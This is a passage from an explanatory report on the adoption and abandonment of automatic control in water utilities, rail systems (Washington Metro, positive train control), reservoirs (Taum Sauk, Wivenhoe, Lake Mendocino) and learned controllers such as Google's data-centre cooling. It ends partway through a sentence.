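Utilities' caution probably depends more on the size of the saving, and whether a regulator recognises it, than on public ownership. Ownership could matter because a refinery's owners keep the extra profit, while a public utility may have to pass savings on to its customers. Strifling and colleagues list water pricing and a lack of rules that reward innovation among the barriers. But utilities told Rapp and colleagues that they wanted to save money, and Louisville and South Bend, which faced expensive federal requirements,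 pursued automated control partly to avoid construction costs. A Wisconsin city can't avoid construction by buying a valve if regulators give it no credit for the valve. Neither American survey compared public and private utilities under the same rules, which would be a better test of whether ownership matters.

Operators may worry more about blame than the engineers who plan the works do. A sewer overflow in heavy rain is often legal and has no single victim, whereas the owner of a flooded basement will want to know why a gate was shut. Louisville's operators feared this. The Wisconsin engineers ranked public safety below cost and maintenance, but few of them dealt with combined sewers, where a mistake can put sewage into homes, so their answers are weak evidence of how operators feel during a storm.

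The third possibility is that a tank is easier to pay for than a programmer. A city can borrow for a tank and spread the cost over decades, but software needs skilled staff every year. Maintenance ranked second among the Wisconsin concerns, the Danish staff had no time to learn about RTC, and American drinking-water utilities struggled to find people with the right skills. None of the studies compared how utilities finance tanks and software, so the evidence is stronger for the staffing problem than for the borrowing advantage. Office software also fits this pattern, since a utility can use it without building and maintaining a model of its pipes.

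Lack of information is at least as well supported by direct evidence as any of these explanations. Many engineers did not know what control would achieve in their own network, and finding out took time and money. Some would have found that it achieved little. Van der Werf and colleagues warn that the benefit is not significant everywhere, even where the investment is large. For example, a town with separate storm sewers, no order to build more storage and one pump for each tank may not need more automation than it already has.

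## Accidents that ended automatic control and accidents that made it compulsory

Most water utilities decided slowly whether to automate, weighing costs and staff, but an accident can force a decision within days. After a collision in June 2009, Washington's Metro stopped driving its trains automatically for 15 years. A collision in California nine months earlier had led Congress to make automatic protection compulsory on much of the US rail network. When automatic pumps overfilled a Missouri reservoir in 2005 and it burst, investigators mostly blamed neglected sensors, a poor dam and bad management.

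### Driving and protection on the Washington Metro

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) opened Metro in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves while an operator watched from the cab. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection (ATP) prevents collisions by sending each train a maximum speed, which drops to zero if the train ahead is too close. ATP works the same way whether ATO or a person is driving, much as a refinery's safety system works whatever the controller is doing.

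Automatic train protection (ATP) detects trains with track circuits, which send a coded signal through the rails from one end of a section of track to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, ATP treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so ATP treats the section as occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, which delays trains but is safe. The dangerous fault is a false signal that reaches the receiver while a train is in the section.

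The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found such a fault in a track circuit near Fort Totten station. According to its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), technicians had just replaced one part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. The transmitter was also producing an unwanted oscillation, which at the higher power leaked through the equipment racks into the receiver. The receiver registered it as the real signal, so the circuit detected almost no trains for five days.

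A train that ATP cannot detect gets no speed command, so it brakes. Most trains had enough momentum to reach the next section, where ATP detected them again. On 22 June, train 214 entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, below the permitted 45, because its operator was following another train closely. Train 214 stopped inside the section. ATP then treated the track as clear and sent the train behind, 112, a speed command of 55 mph. ATO accelerated train 112 as designed. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train until the operator of train 112 had too little time to brake. She and eight other people on her train died.

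The operator of train 214 had been driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust automatic train operation (ATO) to stop the train in the right place at stations. The NTSB concluded that the track circuit would have failed to detect his train under manual or automatic control, and that an automatic train could have been moving just as slowly in heavy traffic.

Staff in the control centre had little chance of spotting the danger. Metro's track circuits generated about 8,000 alarms a week, or 48 an hour, and the alarms from the faulty circuit cancelled themselves. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers had devised a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about it.

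### Fifteen years of driving by hand

Metro switched off automatic train operation on every line after the crash, although that system had worked. Its operators still depended on automatic train protection and the same track circuits, which had failed.

Metro still had a reasonable case for driving trains by hand at first. Braking distance at 25 mph is only about a fifth of that at 55 mph. If the operator of train 112 had driven as cautiously as the operator ahead of her, she might have stopped in time. When engineers later tested Metro's track circuits, they found the unwanted oscillation in 208 transmitters, and eight circuits needed correction. Until they had done this, a cautious driver offered some extra protection against a fault that nobody could rule out.

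That argument weakened as Metro repaired the system. Railway Gazette reports that the agency replaced its older track circuits with a more reliable model, began following the manufacturers' maintenance recommendations and gave controllers better tools for finding detection failures. It also adjusted the markers that trains use to determine their position.

Metro then needed approval from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent body that oversees the system. WMSC's *Minutes* (2024) describe a review of nearly five years in which Metro could not use ATO in passenger service. Since the review ended in December 2024, it can explain only about the last third of the delay. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, gives another reason in an interview for McMurray's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026). He says the crash had nothing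 to do with ATO but "paralyzed" Metro's plans for automation for many years.

A few operators used ATO anyway. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes one who switched it on in March 2023 out of curiosity and ran past a station. The operator later admitted using it on an earlier trip to rest tired hands. A year later, another operator took an empty train through seven stations in ATO. Refinery operators were more often caught switching the automation off.

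### What happened when automatic driving returned

ATO returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025 and to the remaining three on 15 June. An operator stays in the cab, and drives manually in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line.

| | Mostly manual | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Red Line, end to end (minutes) | 70 | 62 |
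| Average passenger trip (minutes) | 25 | 23.5 |
| Operating cost per mile in service | $13.25 | $12.38 |
| Station overruns, 1 January to 29 October | 111 (2024) | 538 (2025) |

The Red Line times come from *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025), and the trip times and costs come from WMATA (2026). ATO was not the only reason journeys became faster. Metro also raised its top speed to the original 75 mph (Vantuono, 2025, *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*), which would have saved time even under manual control.

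Station overruns, in which a train stops beyond its mark on the platform, became much more common. The counts in the table are from WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). WMSC had earlier counted 155 overruns by the start of October 2024, but even using that count, the rate roughly tripled. The comparison understates the effect of ATO because most lines were still under manual control for the first five months of 2025.

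WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) traces one cluster of overruns, at Judiciary Square, to newer railcars that falsely detected position markers. Automatic train operation (ATO) uses these markers to calculate how far the train is from its stopping point. The fault did not involve automatic train protection. In April 2025 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission nevertheless refused to let Metro extend ATO to the Green Line. Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, argued that overruns were a matter of reliability, not safety, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). Metro added that it knew of no comparable agency that tracked them as safety events.

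WMSC relented in May. In June it approved the last three lines on six conditions, including further analysis of overruns and a review of operator training. A year later, Metro's board heard that trains were overrunning stations an average of 7.5 times a day, or about once in every 5,000 stops, so few passengers will notice. But that daily average is about four times the one in WMSC's 2025 figures, so either overruns have become more frequent or the two bodies count them differently.

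### Was manual driving safer?

Operators were clearly better than ATO at stopping in the right place. But Metro told its board in June 2026 that no train in ATO had run past a red signal, which is much more dangerous because another train may be on the track beyond it.

Metro's first evidence that automatic train operation (ATO) reduced red-signal overruns was weak. Between mid-December 2024 and early April 2025, trains passed three red signals on the manual lines and none on the automatic Red Line. But Metro's figures imply that ATO was making only about a sixth of all station stops, so three overruns scattered at random would all have happened on the manual lines about six times in ten.

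The later record is stronger evidence, because ATO has been the normal mode on every line since June 2025, but it is less encouraging. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) counts 14 red-signal overruns in 2024, when operators drove almost all the trains, and 11 in 2025. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 12 in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. The total has hardly fallen, and if Metro is right about ATO, people were driving in every overrun since ATO returned.

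Some of these overruns happened in rail yards, where people still drive by hand. Others happened when part of the automatic system was unavailable. In February 2026, after staff had disconnected ATP on a train, its operator exceeded the 15 mph limit that applies in that case and passed a red signal. In March another operator passed a red signal after entering a fallback mode without permission. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) examined four trains that had moved with ATP disconnected on one February night. For three of them, controllers neither had the passengers get off first nor told the operator to keep to the lower speed.

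Bainbridge would have expected trouble here because operators now seldom drive by hand, but there are too few overruns to confirm it. WMSC calls the increase in 2026 statistically significant, but if the underlying rate had not changed, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of at least 11 of the 23 overruns falling in the last six months. ATO also runs in easier conditions, because Metro switches it off in bad weather and around track workers.

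Manual driving was therefore probably no safer for most of the 15 years, and may have been slightly more dangerous. A better test would compare red-signal overruns per mile before 2009, during the manual years and since automatic operation returned, with yards and equipment failures counted separately. Collision counts would be less useful. For example, NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2012) describes a November 2009 collision in which a Metro train hit a standing train in a yard, injuring three people. Operators still drive by hand in yards, so the ban on ATO probably made no difference to that collision.

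### Chatsworth and compulsory train protection

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people. NTSB (2010) found that the Metrolink engineer had been sending text messages. It listed the lack of positive train control as a contributing cause and concluded that a working system would have stopped the train before the signal.

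Positive train control (PTC), like Metro's ATP, is a protection system that leaves the driving to a person. According to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020), PTC is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

Within weeks of the crash, Congress made PTC compulsory on certain main lines, with a deadline of the end of 2015. By October 2008, two of the largest freight railways were already warning that the system's complexity might prevent them from finishing in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Full coverage of September 2008 Metrolink crash and aftermath*. In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* explains that railways meeting certain conditions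 could have until the end of 2020 to complete operational work, but the extra time did not apply to installing the hardware.

The hardest remaining step was getting different railways' equipment to work together. American trains often run on another company's track, so a locomotive's equipment has to work with the other railway's signals. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a report by Congress's audit office, says that regulators still considered eight railways at risk of missing the final 2020 deadline. On 29 December that year, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. Luczak's *100% PTC* lists 41 railways that had to comply, 28 of them commuter lines.

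The same need for compatible equipment helps explain why railways had not done this unprompted. PTC protects a train only if both the train and the track have it. If half of the trains and half of the track are equipped, and trains run everywhere equally, only a quarter of the mileage is protected. The first railway to invest therefore gets little for its money unless its neighbours follow, and the whole programme cost billions of dollars. Fatal collisions are also rare on any one railway, and PTC by itself does not enable a railway to carry more freight. A refinery could install MPC without waiting for others and keep the profit. The railways were more like the owners of Spanish solar farms before the 2025 blackout, who had little to gain from better voltage control.

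A compulsory rule solves this problem, although 12 years is a long wait. The Los Angeles Times' *Final report on deadly Metrolink crash comes down to signal color* credits the Chatsworth crash with prompting the law, though Congress might have acted anyway.

### Taum Sauk and the sensors that came loose

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a reservoir on a mountain and later letting it run down through turbines. Its owner, AmerenUE, relied on automatic controls to stop the pumps when the reservoir was full. On 14 December 2005 the pumps did not stop in time. Water ran over the top, and a section of the wall about 700 feet wide gave way, releasing more than a billion gallons down the mountain. The Southeast Missourian's *Report says rebuilding reservoir a viable option* reports that nobody died, but that the flood washed a park superintendent, his wife and their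 three children out of their home and injured them.

The controls calculated the water level from pressure sensors, which measure the weight of the water above them. The sensors had broken free of their anchors. A sensor that drifts up three feet reads three feet too low, so the pumps keep running until the water is three feet too high.

The FERC Independent Panel of Consultants' *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), written for the federal energy regulator, examined AmerenUE's separate emergency probes, which were supposed to stop the pumps if the water touched them. Somebody had set the probes too high. The programming had also changed. Previously either probe could stop the pumps, but a drawing from February 2005 shows that both now had to be wet for a minute. Requiring both probes reduces false alarms but makes the protection much weaker. If each probe fails on one demand in 100 and the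 failures are independent, a system that needs only one probe to work fails once in 10,000 demands, while a system that needs both fails about once in 50.

AmerenUE had plenty of warning before the Taum Sauk reservoir collapsed. Water had gone over the top in September, and two days later its staff discovered that the level readings were wrong. They adjusted the readings instead of fixing the sensors, and the company did not tell the federal regulator. The staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" and a management failure, according to Water Power Magazine. They added that AmerenUE usually ran the plant with too little operating margin. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Construction and controls played role in Taum Sauk reservoir collapse* reports that the company's own consultants also found that the dam was badly designed.

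Federal regulators accepted the company's plan to rebuild, and the plant returned to service in 2010 with a new dam. The criticism had been about how the automatic system was maintained and about changes to its protection, which were of a kind that the IEC's standard requires process plants to review beforehand.

### Why the accidents led in different directions

Blame explains much of why some accidents ended automatic control and others made it compulsory. At Chatsworth, a person made the mistake, and the NTSB could name the equipment that would have prevented it. At Taum Sauk, investigators blamed the people who had left the sensors loose. At Fort Totten, the NTSB blamed a track circuit and poor maintenance, yet Metro gave up automatic driving. Passengers had seen an automatic train run into a stopped one, and the distinction between ATO and ATP was probably hard to explain to them.

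Having an easy alternative also mattered. Every Metro train had an operator who could drive it, so the agency could switch off ATO at once and accept slower, more expensive journeys. At Taum Sauk, switching the pumps by hand would have helped only if someone went to look at the water, because an operator in a control room would have been reading the same sensors. At Chatsworth, manual driving without automatic protection had already failed.

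Metro's decision was hard to reverse because the agency could stop using ATO by itself but later needed WMSC's agreement to start again. WMSC wanted evidence from a system that Metro could not run with passengers, so Metro tested trains without passengers and started with only the Red Line. Overruns there then gave WMSC a reason to delay the next line. With PTC, by contrast, Congress made railways justify every extension of the time they spent without it.

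Metro may not be able to fall back on manual driving for much longer. In April 2026 its board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion that could let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. The president of the Transport Workers Union told McMurray that passengers would then have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail, while Clarke said Metro would still need staff to respond to emergencies. If Metro no longer keeps enough trained operators, it could not return to manual driving overnight after another accident like Fort Totten, and would have to find the fault quickly or close the line.

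## Liability for operating decisions at dams

Flood victims can sue a dam operator for releasing too much water or releasing it too late. Dams are therefore a good place to examine whether fear of lawsuits deters operators from using new control methods. Engineers at Wivenhoe Dam in Australia ended up in court over forecasts they had not used to set releases. The US Army Corps of Engineers spent years testing how to use forecasts for this purpose at Lake Mendocino in California.

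### A sensible release can turn out badly

A dam that both stores drinking water and controls floods normally keeps the upper part of its reservoir empty. Suppose this empty space is 40 million cubic metres and a forecast storm could bring 60 million. Releasing 20 million over the two days before the storm would make room for all of it. The release would average about 116 cubic metres per second, and the river can carry 300 without flooding the town below.

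If the storm misses, the city loses 20 million cubic metres of drinking water. If the rain falls downstream of the dam during the release and the tributaries bring 250 cubic metres per second, the river reaches 366 and floods the town. The chances and costs here are invented.

| Where the rain falls | Chance | Cost if the operator holds the water | Cost if the operator releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
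| Above the dam | 20% | $100 million | $0 |
| Somewhere else | 70% | $0 | $4 million |
| Below the dam | 10% | $0 | $34 million |
| Average | | $20 million | $6.2 million |

Releasing the water costs, on average, less than a third as much as holding it. But a court hears only about the outcome that happened, and four times in five the operator would have done better to hold the water. One time in ten, the release floods people who would otherwise have stayed dry.

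### Brisbane, January 2011

The public authority Seqwater owns Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River upstream of Brisbane. The dam can hold 1,165 billion litres for water supply and another 1,180 billion for floods (Ford and Gardner, 2021, *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*). The operating manual put the safety of the dam first, then protection of urban areas, then keeping rural bridges open. As the predicted reservoir level rose, the engineers were supposed to switch from protecting the bridges to protecting the city and, above 74 metres, to protecting the dam itself.

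On 2 January 2011 the reservoir was about 10 centimetres above its full supply level and little rain was forecast. The duty engineer closed the gates and declared the flood operation over. Forecasts worsened from the next day, but releases did not resume until the afternoon of 7 January. For the next two days the engineers kept releases low enough to leave the remaining bridges open. On the morning of 9 January the forecast for the next 24 hours was 40 to 60 millimetres of rain, but more than 140 fell.

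By 11 January the reservoir level was above 74 metres, and the engineers opened the gates until the outflow reached 7,464 cubic metres per second. The river at Moggill, on the edge of Brisbane, peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres per second; urban damage began at 4,000, according to the manual. Between 39 and 51 per cent of the peak flow came from the dam, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

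The engineers had a flood model and forecasts from the Bureau of Meteorology, but they decided themselves how far to open the gates for these releases. They based those decisions on rain that had already fallen, which they called "rain on the ground". Their employers later argued that rainfall forecasts were far too uncertain to use for anything more than general awareness and reducing releases.

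### The 2019 judgment and accepted practice

In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a sports shop sued on behalf of about 6,870 flood victims. Justice Beech-Jones of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found for the shop and held Seqwater, SunWater (a government-owned company) and the State of Queensland responsible for the negligence of the engineers they employed.

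The judge began with the manual, which mentioned rainfall forecasts twelve times and required the engineers to use them to predict the reservoir level and choose a strategy. Because the manual required this while acknowledging that forecasts were unreliable, he did not have to decide whether using them was a good idea in general. The engineers had planned no more than 12 to 15 hours ahead, as if no more rain would fall above the dam. Three of them testified about how they had understood the manual, but he did not believe they had acted on any such understanding at the time.

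In his view, a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast but could reject the eight-day one. Releases could take the reservoir below its full supply level only by the amount of water expected to return under the one-day forecast, so little drinking water was at risk.

The defendants also argued that they had followed accepted professional practice. Under Queensland law, professionals do not breach their duty if they act in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners widely accept as competent. The defendants brought evidence that operators at other dams based their decisions on rain that had already fallen. Beech-Jones found no such general practice in Australia, and found that each dam's manual usually specified whether to use forecasts, depending on the catchment, the dam and the local weather. The profession did generally expect engineers to follow their dam's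 manual, which these engineers had not done.

An American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), shows that a court can find negligence even when the defendant followed common practice. Two coal barges were lost in a gale while being towed along the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, and no law required them to. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

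Hand's reasoning applies most easily to equipment like the radio, which cost little and was fairly reliable. A dam owner, by contrast, may need years of study to find out whether forecasts are good enough for one river. Queensland's rule also gives much more weight to common practice than Hand did. An engineer there can defend an old method by showing that respected colleagues still use it, unless the court finds their opinion irrational or contrary to written law.

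### Why Seqwater won in 2021

SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed and won. The appeal judges applied a more lenient standard from section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act. A public authority is liable under that section only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable.

Beech-Jones had refused to apply section 36 for two reasons. First, he read the law as making flood control one of Seqwater's statutory functions only once it had produced certain plans, which it had not done. Second, he reasoned that the negligence was that of individual engineers, who were not public authorities, and that their employers were only answerable for them. The appeal judges rejected both reasons because Seqwater's founding law gave it the job of flood control, which it could do only through engineers. *Application of s 36 of the Civil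 Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the state government's lawyers at Crown Law, says the ruling gives public authorities more scope to defend negligence claims.

The appeal judges also read the manual differently from Beech-Jones. Suppose forecast rain would raise the reservoir from 68 to 75 metres with the gates shut, but only to 72 with the planned releases. Beech-Jones thought the manual's "predicted" level assumed no releases, so the engineers would have to switch to saving the dam. The appeal judges thought it meant the level the engineers expected after allowing for releases. According to Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the flood victims, the judges reasoned that ignoring releases would push engineers into protecting the city when it was in no danger.

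This removed much of the case against the engineers. Ford and Gardner report that the appeal judges thought conditions late on 7 January supported a move towards protecting the city, but did not accept that a competent engineer had to make that move. The four engineers' agreement also helped Seqwater, according to *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), a note on the case by the law firm Barry Nilsson. Agreement among four colleagues is much weaker evidence than the practice of a whole profession, but the test was also much easier to pass.

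Seqwater won its appeal, but Maurice Blackburn reports that the judges rejected its ground about forecasts, so the ruling did not permit engineers to ignore them. The flood would have been serious even under better management. The best release sequence the expert witnesses proposed would have cut the peak at Moggill from 10,700 to about 8,300 cubic metres per second, still twice the flow at which damage began.

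According to InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022, which ended the victims' claim for $440 million. The settlement with SunWater and the state, which covered their half of the liability, still stands, according to *Wivenhoe Dam*, a page by Omni Bridgeway, which funded the lawsuit. A court had approved the settlement four months before Seqwater won.

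### How Lake Mendocino got a forecast rule

Coyote Valley Dam holds back Lake Mendocino on a branch of California's Russian River. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers controls the flood space at the top of the lake, and the local utility, Sonoma Water, controls the water supply stored below it. For decades the Corps had to release any winter water above a fixed level as soon as it safely could, even when no rain was coming.

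Forecast-informed reservoir operations let the Corps keep some of that water while the outlook is dry. A committee from the Corps, Sonoma Water, the weather service and several research bodies began studying the idea in 2014. In *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020) tested four versions on river flows from 1985 to 2017 and on simulated floods expected once in 200 or 500 years. All four stored more water for the summer and slightly reduced total expected flood damage, but expected damage along one stretch of the river rose by up to about 2 per cent. A property owner there could complain about the plan even though it was better for the valley as a whole.

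The simplest version uses a single forecast of how much water will flow into the lake over the next five days.

| Five-day inflow forecast (acre-feet) | Permitted winter storage |
|---|---|
| Up to 15,000 | 11,000 acre-feet above the old limit |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | The old limit |
| Over 20,000 | 10,000 acre-feet below the old limit |

The limit rises again only when the forecast is 3,000 acre-feet (about 3.7 million cubic metres) below the threshold, which keeps the limit from flipping back and forth.

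The other three versions use many 15-day forecasts. A program simulates the reservoir under each forecast with no releases and counts how many would push the lake above its summer limit. If 10 out of 40 do so by the fifth day, when the rules allow only 10 per cent, the program looks for a release that cuts the number to four. It starts with the same no-release assumption that divided the Australian judges, but the rules specify when to add releases, so nobody has to interpret the word "predicted".

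Before changing the manual, the Corps tried the method on the lake itself, under temporary permissions called deviations. The winter of 2019 was wet and brought no lasting gain. That February, the forecasts missed that a storm would stall over the river, and the operators had less warning than they expected. The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with over 11,000 acre-feet (19 per cent) more water than it would have held under the old rules. According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

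The Corps approved the new manual on 8 October 2025. It allows up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage, a tenth of the lake's capacity, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). Sonoma Water estimates that operators stored 20 per cent more water in the first year under the manual.

The cap is the main safeguard because it limits how much water the Corps must release when a storm appears. Releasing that water takes two days, and it needs another one to three to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville, according to Talbot and Yeates's slides for the Corps, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2026). The forecast therefore has to be good three to five days ahead. One of the committee's versions had no fixed winter limit and would have raised typical May storage by 27 per cent,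 compared with 20 per cent for the version it recommended. Jasperse and colleagues write that the version without a fixed limit went beyond what reservoir operators were confident enough to use.

The system is still only advisory. Sonoma Water runs the forecasting program at least once a day in winter and spring and sends recommended releases to the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose staff decide. The Corps said in the notice for its draft environmental assessment, *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), that its operators would "retain full operational control and authority". Keeping a person in charge may partly reflect concern about blame, but it is weak evidence of that, because a daily decision leaves staff plenty of time to think and the Corps had no proven closed-loop system to use instead.

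### Where the method has spread

By July 2026 the Corps counted 20 dams in its programme: six in California, 13 in Oregon and one in Washington state. Most were still being studied or had only temporary permissions. A multi-year deviation is in force at nearby Lake Sonoma, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page by CW3E, the Scripps centre that helps run the project. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that the Corps will consider the method as it updates the manuals for Oroville and New Bullards Bar, two larger Californian dams.

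Talbot and Yeates, who run the programme, value the extra water in three of the pilot lakes at $124.8 million since 2020, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. The figures leave out the Corps' ordinary operating costs. The method will also suit the West Coast better than the central and south-eastern United States, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the heavy rain and forecasts are less reliable. Heavy rain on the West Coast mostly comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can track across the Pacific.

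### When following the manual protects an operator

At Wivenhoe, the risk of liability depended more on the manual's instructions than on whether a method was old or new. The previous version of the manual tied strategies to the observed water level, so an engineer following it who worked from rain that had already fallen would have been much easier to defend.

Queensland law also protected a dam owner who followed the approved manual, if the owner acted honestly and without negligence. Any remaining liability passed to the state. But a manual gives less protection where it leaves room for judgment or is unclear. Seqwater spent years in court partly because judges disagreed about what a "predicted" level was.

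Operators are probably most exposed to liability when they depart from the manual because they think it is out of date. All the relevant experts at the Wivenhoe trial agreed that engineers had to follow the manual, and Beech-Jones held that a competent engineer could not refuse to do so merely because they disagreed with it. Liability therefore favours the status quo wherever the manual predates good forecasts. The Corps avoided this problem by approving each deviation in advance, so its operators could try the new method without breaking the rules.

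*The T.J. Hooper* suggests that an owner could be negligent for keeping an old manual in use. Public bodies face less of this risk because courts often protect their planning decisions, as they did when residents sued some American cities over flooded basements. The people who can change a manual may therefore have less to fear from a lawsuit than the engineers who work under it.

Fear of damages is a poor explanation for the Corps' own slowness. Since 1928 a federal law has largely shielded the US government from liability for flood damage, although owners can still claim that the government has in effect taken their property. One reason the Corps moved slowly was its regulations, which, as amended in 2016, allowed forecasts in planning but said that releases should follow observed conditions as far as practicable. Another was the process of updating water control manuals, which Malasavage,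 a Corps manager, describes as "expensive, tedious, contentious, linear" in the slides *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*. Jasperse and colleagues write that operators would also regard any use of the emergency spillway as a failure, even though its designers expected it to carry water in very large floods. This suggests that blame can matter to operators even when they have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

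In 2024 Congress told the Corps to include forecast-informed operations, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a dam's operating manual. The wording of those manuals will affect their operators' exposure to liability. Wivenhoe's manual required engineers to use forecasts, so ignoring them was a breach. Lake Mendocino's manual allows extra storage at the Corps' discretion, so an operator who distrusts a dry forecast can release the water and still comply.

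## Learned controllers in working plants, 2016 to 2026

In a learned controller, machine learning fits the decision rule, or the model behind it, to data, whereas engineers wrote the release rules that the forecasting program at Lake Mendocino applies. In 2016, Google began using a learned controller to advise its data-centre operators. Companies have since let learned controllers run cooling plants, a distillation column in Japan, automotive production lines and three units at a US refinery.

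### How a learned controller differs from MPC

Engineers also fit the models in ordinary model predictive control (MPC) to data from step tests. But they choose the form of the model beforehand, with one response curve for each pair of variables and effects that add up. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers and can fit far more complicated relationships, so its behaviour depends much more on the training data.

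Some learned controllers use a neural network in place of the step-test model. The network predicts the result of each possible action, and ordinary software picks the best one. Others run without a model. They use a policy, a decision rule fitted by machine learning that converts sensor readings directly into settings. Engineers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, normally in a simulator, scores each result, and adjusts the policy to get higher scores.

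| | MPC with a step-test model | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers fit | How each measurement responds to each input | The rule that converts readings into settings |
| What they can inspect | Response curves, forecasts, planned moves and limits | Mainly the settings it chooses in tests |
| When a limit or price changes | They enter the new value | They may have to train the policy again |
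| Outside the range of the data | The forecast may be wrong, but in a predictable way | Behaviour is hard to predict |
| When most of the computing happens | While the plant runs | During training |

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these differences. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) calls MPC highly interpretable because it produces a list of planned moves and their expected results. A large controller like the one at Burnaby can still be hard to follow.

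Suppose engineers have tested steam increases of up to 3 tonnes per hour and found that each extra tonne per hour warms a tray by 2 °C. For an increase of 10 tonnes per hour, which is outside the tested range, the step-test model forecasts a rise of 20 °C. This may be badly wrong, but anyone can work out the forecast in advance. A neural network fitted to the same data might forecast a rise of 20 °C, no change or a fall, and nobody would know which without running it.

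Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a process stays stable or settles exactly at its set point. They expect industrial users to have to combine it with established methods, such as by having a learned scheduler send targets to a model predictive controller (MPC), which keeps the process within its limits.

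*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google controller as both reinforcement learning and MPC, which shows how blurred the boundary between them is. The controller adjusted fans and water valves on a server floor. It began with no information about how the floor responded, made small random changes within a safe range for three hours, and fitted a linear model to the results. It then planned ahead and revised the plan every 30 seconds, much as a refinery controller does every minute.

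The researchers also tried a model fitted to a week of ordinary operating records, which held 56 times as much data. At similar water temperatures and server loads, cooling cost 3 to 12 per cent more with that model. Each model ran for only about a day, but there is good reason to expect this result. If a valve always opens just enough to cancel any extra heat, the temperature stays at 20 °C, and a model that forecasts 20 °C whatever the valve does will fit the records perfectly. That model is useless for choosing a valve setting. Refinery engineers disturb their plants in step tests to avoid the same problem.

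### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. Its researchers had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how much energy the whole building would use for each unit of energy its computers used. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within limits.

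The 40 per cent reduction applied only to energy used for cooling. DeepMind reported a 15 per cent reduction in all energy used for purposes other than computing. If a building uses 12 kilowatt-hours of such energy for every 100 that its computers use, a 15 per cent cut saves 1.8 kilowatt-hours, or 1.6 per cent of the building's total.

The 2016 system was advisory. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, project leader Jim Gao recalls that he and the plant operators first thought its recommendations must be wrong. They tried them anyway, and energy use fell. But the operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for new settings to enter by hand.

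*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data centre operators asked whether the company could get the same savings without the manual work of following the AI's advice. They were asking for more automation, whereas refinery operators had often switched it off. The advice had already taught the data centre operators some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines.

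By August 2018 the system was running in closed loop at several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected the sensor readings, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the site. Google built in eight safeguards:

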